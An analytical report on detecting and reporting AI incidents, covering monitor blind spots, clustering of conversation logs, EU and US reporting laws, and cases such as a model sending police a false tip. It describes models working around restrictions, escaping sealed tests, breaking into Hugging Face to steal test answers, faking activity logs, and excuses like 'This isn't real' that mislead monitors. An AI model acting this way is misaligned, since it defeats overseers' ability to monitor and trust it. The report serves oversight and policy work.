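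Adding monitors helps less when they share a blind spot. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of incidents. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of incidents get past both. But if 5% of incidents contain an excuse that misleads any monitor that reads it, and the remaining mistakes are independent, 5.3% get past both. A third monitor of the same kind lowers this only to 5.0%.

Hiding the model's reasoning from every monitor would cause them to miss other incidents. In the incident with the internal research model, the offline monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written in its reasoning that it had caused harm. When given only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged nothing. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigating any alarm from either version, would have caught all three incidents, but it would also roughly double the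 cost and produce more false alarms.

Lowering the alarm threshold is less practical. Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions, so even a 1% flag rate would produce about 19 flags, and an alarm that went off after one flag would have caught it. But if the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, that alarm would also go off in about 85% of harmless runs of that length.

A network log avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. A sealed test should have no outside connections, so a single one justifies stopping the run. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly. It has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and unexpected internet access, and reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. That is weak evidence that it would catch something new, because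 Anthropic built it after the incidents.

### A false murder tip that took 81 days to reach the police

A month after the September assessment, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious cases on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

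In one case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. It was supposed to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

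Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The tip would have looked like any other spam to the police. Anthropic could not have singled out this run by searching for signs of internet access, because the task was to browse the web. Searching for form submissions on police websites would have found it easily, but only if someone had thought to do that.

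Anthropic describes most of the actions in its October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Three of the four security incidents had a similar trigger. A developer could therefore search for obstacles instead of harms, by finding every run in which a website refused access or a target did not respond and checking what the model did next. This would catch workarounds nobody had listed in advance and supply the missing exposure count, the number of runs in which the model met an obstacle.

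Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour reliably.

### Looking for patterns nobody has described

Searching for obstacles still requires someone to choose what to look for. Clustering starts with all the records and groups similar ones, so it can reveal a pattern nobody had thought of. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, does this with customers' conversations. Claude summarises each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group. Analysts see the descriptions instead of the conversations.

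Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. As with the distillation campaigns, a classifier that judged the conversations one at a time could have passed them all.

To protect privacy, Clio shows a cluster only if it includes a minimum number of users or conversations. Without a minimum, a cluster of three conversations about a lawsuit against a small-town school could identify the teacher who wrote them. But the same rule can hide a rare failure. Suppose a failure affects 20 out of a million conversations, each with a different user. If the minimum is 100 users, analysts will never see a cluster of those failures, however serious they are.

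Analysing six million conversations would raise the number of affected users to about 120 and reveal the cluster, provided the failure keeps affecting new people. If the same 20 people keep experiencing it, the number stays at 20 and more data doesn't help. The people at greatest risk from a correlated rare failure may be a small, stable group like this.

Some newer tools use differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published results barely depend on any one person. Urania, which Google researchers described in 2025, applies it to chatbot conversations. A simple way to provide the guarantee is to add random noise to each cluster's number of users and publish the cluster only if the result exceeds

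minimum = 1 + ln(1 / 2δ) / ε,

where δ is the acceptable chance of revealing a cluster that contains only one person, and ε sets the amount of noise (a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy). With δ at one in 100 million and ε at 1, the minimum is about 19. A cluster of 30 users would almost certainly appear, while a cluster of 10 would have less than one chance in 10,000. The minimum can therefore be fairly low, but a failure that affects only ten people stays hidden.

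Removing the minimum would not be enough, because clustering tends to group conversations by their main subject. Twenty failures might be spread among clusters about tax, homework and travel, each with thousands of ordinary conversations. Clustering only the conversations that seem to have gone wrong makes a shared failure easier to see, but the developer first needs a way to recognise them.

The most important cluster may be one of the smallest, so an analyst who starts with the largest may reach it late. After the security incidents, Anthropic sorted training episodes in which Mythos 5 had argued its way around a rule. The largest category, at 42.1%, was reasoning that the tests would not check for a violation. The excuse that featured in the Mythos 5 incident, "This isn't real", accounted for 0.5% and ranked sixth of eight categories by size.

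Mythos 5 used the excuse to justify reckless or dishonest actions in about 0.025% of all training episodes, but in 0.65% of episodes early in training on certain tasks that involved using a computer or website. Some of these tasks were faulty and had no working solution. Comparing rates across tasks could have revealed a warning sign that was easy to miss in the overall figures, although Anthropic knew which excuse to look for only after the incident.

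A developer can search customers' conversations for such differences inside a protected system and apply the minimum cluster size only to what people see. The system could report that a small cluster has ten times the expected number of failures without describing the conversations, and a few authorised reviewers could then decide whether to open them. Transcripts of the developer's own tests contain no customers' conversations, so analysts can examine clusters of any size, including a single run.

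## Medical-device and AI law: who must report a trend

Anthropic chose to publish what it found in its test transcripts. Incident-reporting laws usually cover only events that are individually serious, so a company can legally leave a long series of minor failures unreported. Article 88 of the EU's medical-device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), is an exception because it requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not individually serious.

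An increase in the severity of such incidents also counts, as does an increase in side effects the manufacturer expected. But the manufacturer has to report an increase only if it could make the device's risks unacceptable compared with its benefits. MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), draft guidance from a group that represents EU governments, gives the example of adhesive patches that cause more skin rashes than expected, though no single rash would justify a report.

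### What the manufacturer fixes in advance

The manufacturer must write down in advance how often it expects each kind of incident, how long it will observe, and which statistical method it will use to detect an increase. This stops it from choosing a more favorable comparison after incidents rise. But the manufacturer makes all three choices itself, and an expected frequency that is too high can hide a real problem.

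Suppose a manufacturer expects 10 rashes a quarter and treats a count as significant if chance would produce one at least that high less than 5% of the time. The threshold is then 16 rashes. If the true average doubles to 20, a quarter has about an 84% chance of reaching that threshold. If the manufacturer had instead recorded an expected count of 15, the threshold would be 23, and a quarter with a true average of 20 would have only a 28% chance of reaching it.

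To get enough data, MDCG tells manufacturers to count events worldwide, not just in the EU. One report can cover a whole group of devices. If the manufacturer traces a fault to a raw material it also uses in other products, and those products show the same increase, it adds them to the report.

However, Article 88 does not require a breakdown by patient. A tenfold rise in rashes among a small subgroup would barely change the total, so the manufacturer could comply with the law and still miss a correlated rare failure.

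### How Article 88 works in practice

The rule has applied since May 26, 2021, but there seem to be no public figures on how many trend reports manufacturers file or how many lead to a fix. Manufacturers send these reports to national authorities until the EU's device database, EUDAMED, is fully working. The authorities can make their own assessment and order changes.

The draft guidance asks manufacturers to investigate a signal before they file a report. The first report should include any information on the possible cause and an assessment of whether the risk is unacceptable. Because a signal alone is not enough, regulators avoid many false alarms, but manufacturers decide which signals regulators see.

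Some advice to manufacturers is also less demanding than the law's wording. The consultancy Johner Institute points out that the regulation never defines a "trend". In 2024 a manufacturer asked whether it needed to hire a statistician, and the consultant Skorka answered that it could plot its complaints over time and describe what it saw. That may be reasonable for a product with few complaints, but a plot can't establish statistical significance without an expected count and a threshold.

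### What AI laws require

AI software that counts as a medical device is already subject to Article 88. Other AI systems come under newer laws, most of which start from a serious incident:

| Law | What the company must report | Who receives it | Does a rise in minor events count? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU device law, Article 88 | A significant increase in minor incidents | National authorities | Yes | May 2021 |
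| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Nothing routinely, but it must monitor the system after sale | Nobody | Only inside the company | August 2026, in practice probably later |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Only if it amounts to serious harm, such as a large-scale breach of rights | August 2026, in practice probably later |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the riskiest general-purpose models | AI Office and sometimes national authorities | No | August 2025 |
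| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents, within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No | January 2027 |

Articles 72 and 73 cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use for hiring or credit scoring. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists both articles as applicable since August 2, 2026. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, Articles 72 and 73 probably have little practical effect.

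Article 72 comes closest to the device rule because it requires a written monitoring plan. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish a template, which could require expected failure rates and comparisons between subgroups. But a company that found a significant increase in minor failures would still not have to tell a regulator.

Article 73 of the AI Act could cover some patterns of failure. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), includes death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a breach of rights must be large in scale. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives examples such as credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions, and biometric systems that often misidentify people from certain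 backgrounds. Thousands of rejected loan applications could therefore qualify where a single one would not, but the lender could report them only after noticing what the applicants had in common.

The July amendments may help with that. They extend the AI Act's permission to use sensitive personal data to detect bias, when strictly necessary, to organisations that only use an AI system. DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, was in a similar position when it lacked data on students' backgrounds.

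A voluntary code of practice describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet the duty in Article 55 to track and report serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has also published a reporting template. Neither makes a rise in minor failures reportable.

California's and New York's laws apply to developers of the most advanced models and share a definition of a critical safety incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's new office can also write detailed rules. From 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the reports it receives, but this summary can't show patterns among events that nobody had to report.

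### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

In July 2026, Hugging Face detected and shut down an intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to KQED. The models had broken in to steal the answers to a hacking test they were taking. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents joined the attack. On August 10, a state official told California legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

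*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. The law has four categories of reportable incident, and three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth category applies only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

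In July, Arnold and Llerena thought that the deception was arguable and that the higher risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to satisfy. In late August, two weeks after the state official gave his assessment, the evaluation organisation METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception easier to establish. As Arnold and Llerena argue, a threshold like this requires officials to know facts that a report is supposed to supply.

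The threshold also kept similar incidents from being reported together. Anthropic and Meta disclosed comparable escapes within days, and none triggered the California law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May and that its agents hijacked a German website the same month. A regulator with brief reports of all these events could have seen that models at several companies were escaping their tests. Instead, the public learned of them one at a time, mostly through the companies' voluntary disclosures.

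OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

OpenAI now wants California to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would probably include the Hugging Face attack but not the 20 incomplete visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted to the US State Department during tests, because the model used a public form.

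### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations:

- Require reports of near misses.
- Include incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Make it easier to establish which agent carried out an action.
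- Specify which data developers must keep.
- Test "safe harbour" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
- Make developers plan and complete fixes, and share the lessons with the industry.

Reports of near misses would help most with finding patterns, because near misses are more frequent than accidents. If investigators knew which agent acted and had its data, they could compare the incidents and look for a shared trigger. But none of the seven recommendations covers recording how many times a system ran without trouble. Without that exposure count, a regulator could not tell whether a rise in reports came from a more dangerous model or from heavier use.

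In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that the RAISE Act decides whom to regulate by the money and computing power used to train a model. They would instead consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. Cheap models can be dangerous too. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

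They also want reports from the whole supply chain, since the developer of a downloadable model can't see what happens on other people's computers. If 40 companies each lost files to the same model once a year, only a shared register would show the pattern. Matias and Zhang add that the register needs common standards for describing incidents and that reporting must be cheap.

In October 2026, three US federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's safeguards, even if nobody outside is affected. The guidance also defines near misses and sets up channels for sharing both. It does not cover failures that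 customers experience after release.

### Why news stories can't supply rates

Public databases pool AI incidents, but they are a poor substitute for reports from companies. In mid-September 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database showed five recent entries, four linked to news stories and one to a prosecutor's press release. Two of the entries concerned police officers who had misused licence-plate readers. They were added three days apart, although one of the stories dated from October 2022. An analyst who counted entries by the date they were added could mistake these two for a cluster, because that count measures contributors' activity rather than the rate of incidents.

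Another entry described an AI medical scribe that falsely recorded that a patient had used psychedelic mushrooms. Journalists covered the mistake because it was strange and distressing. Hardly any of the mistakes that Fox and colleagues found in AI-written notes would make the news. If the press covers one failure in 1,000 for a famous chatbot and one in 100,000 for an obscure product, the chatbot will appear in the news 100 times as often even if both fail equally often.

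A news-based database also has no count of uses, so nobody can calculate a rate from its entries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, so there is no agreement on what belongs in such a database. These databases can still show that a kind of failure exists and help a developer decide what to look for in its own logs.

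### The case against broader duties

California's emergency office defends the law's narrow scope by saying it was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also favours a focus on demonstrated risks, and notes that there are no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour. Broad reporting duties could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. The Washington air collision supports this concern, since reviewers there judged close encounters one at a time and missed the pattern.

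Trend reporting avoids much of this problem because one report covers many events. A developer that tracks many kinds of failure would still need a multiple-testing correction. It should also investigate before it reports, as device manufacturers do.

To limit the reporting burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events and a brief notice while an urgent one is still under way. Large developers already send California a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Adding counts of failures and uses to these summaries would take much less work than writing up each case.

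Companies may regard those counts as trade secrets, because the counts show how many customers a product has. A regulator can keep them confidential, or accept anonymised and aggregated reports. But secrecy can stop outsiders from checking whether a fix has worked, as with Waymo's school-bus recall.

Privacy is easier to protect in a trend report than in a case report, because reporting counts doesn't require the text of anyone's conversation. An investigation may still need that text, and developers could end up storing more of it under GovAI's proposal to specify which data they must keep. Regulators could reduce the privacy risk by requiring full records only for failures and a small random sample of ordinary uses.

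Hoefer warns that a report on what engineers knew, and when, could help someone sue the company. The Commission's template partly addresses this concern by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and GovAI's safe harbour would go further. Similar legal protection has worked reasonably well for pilots' voluntary reports, although overly broad protection could shield a company that ignored a known fault.

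A duty to report increases in failures also gives companies a reason not to look for them. Arnold and Llerena make this point about risk assessments, which companies may skip or do badly if only the findings trigger a report. They propose minimum requirements for the assessments themselves. For trends, that would mean requiring developers to count failures and uses. Device manufacturers must already collect such data, and Article 72 will require something similar for high-risk AI, but it may not cover a chatbot that people use for everyday advice.
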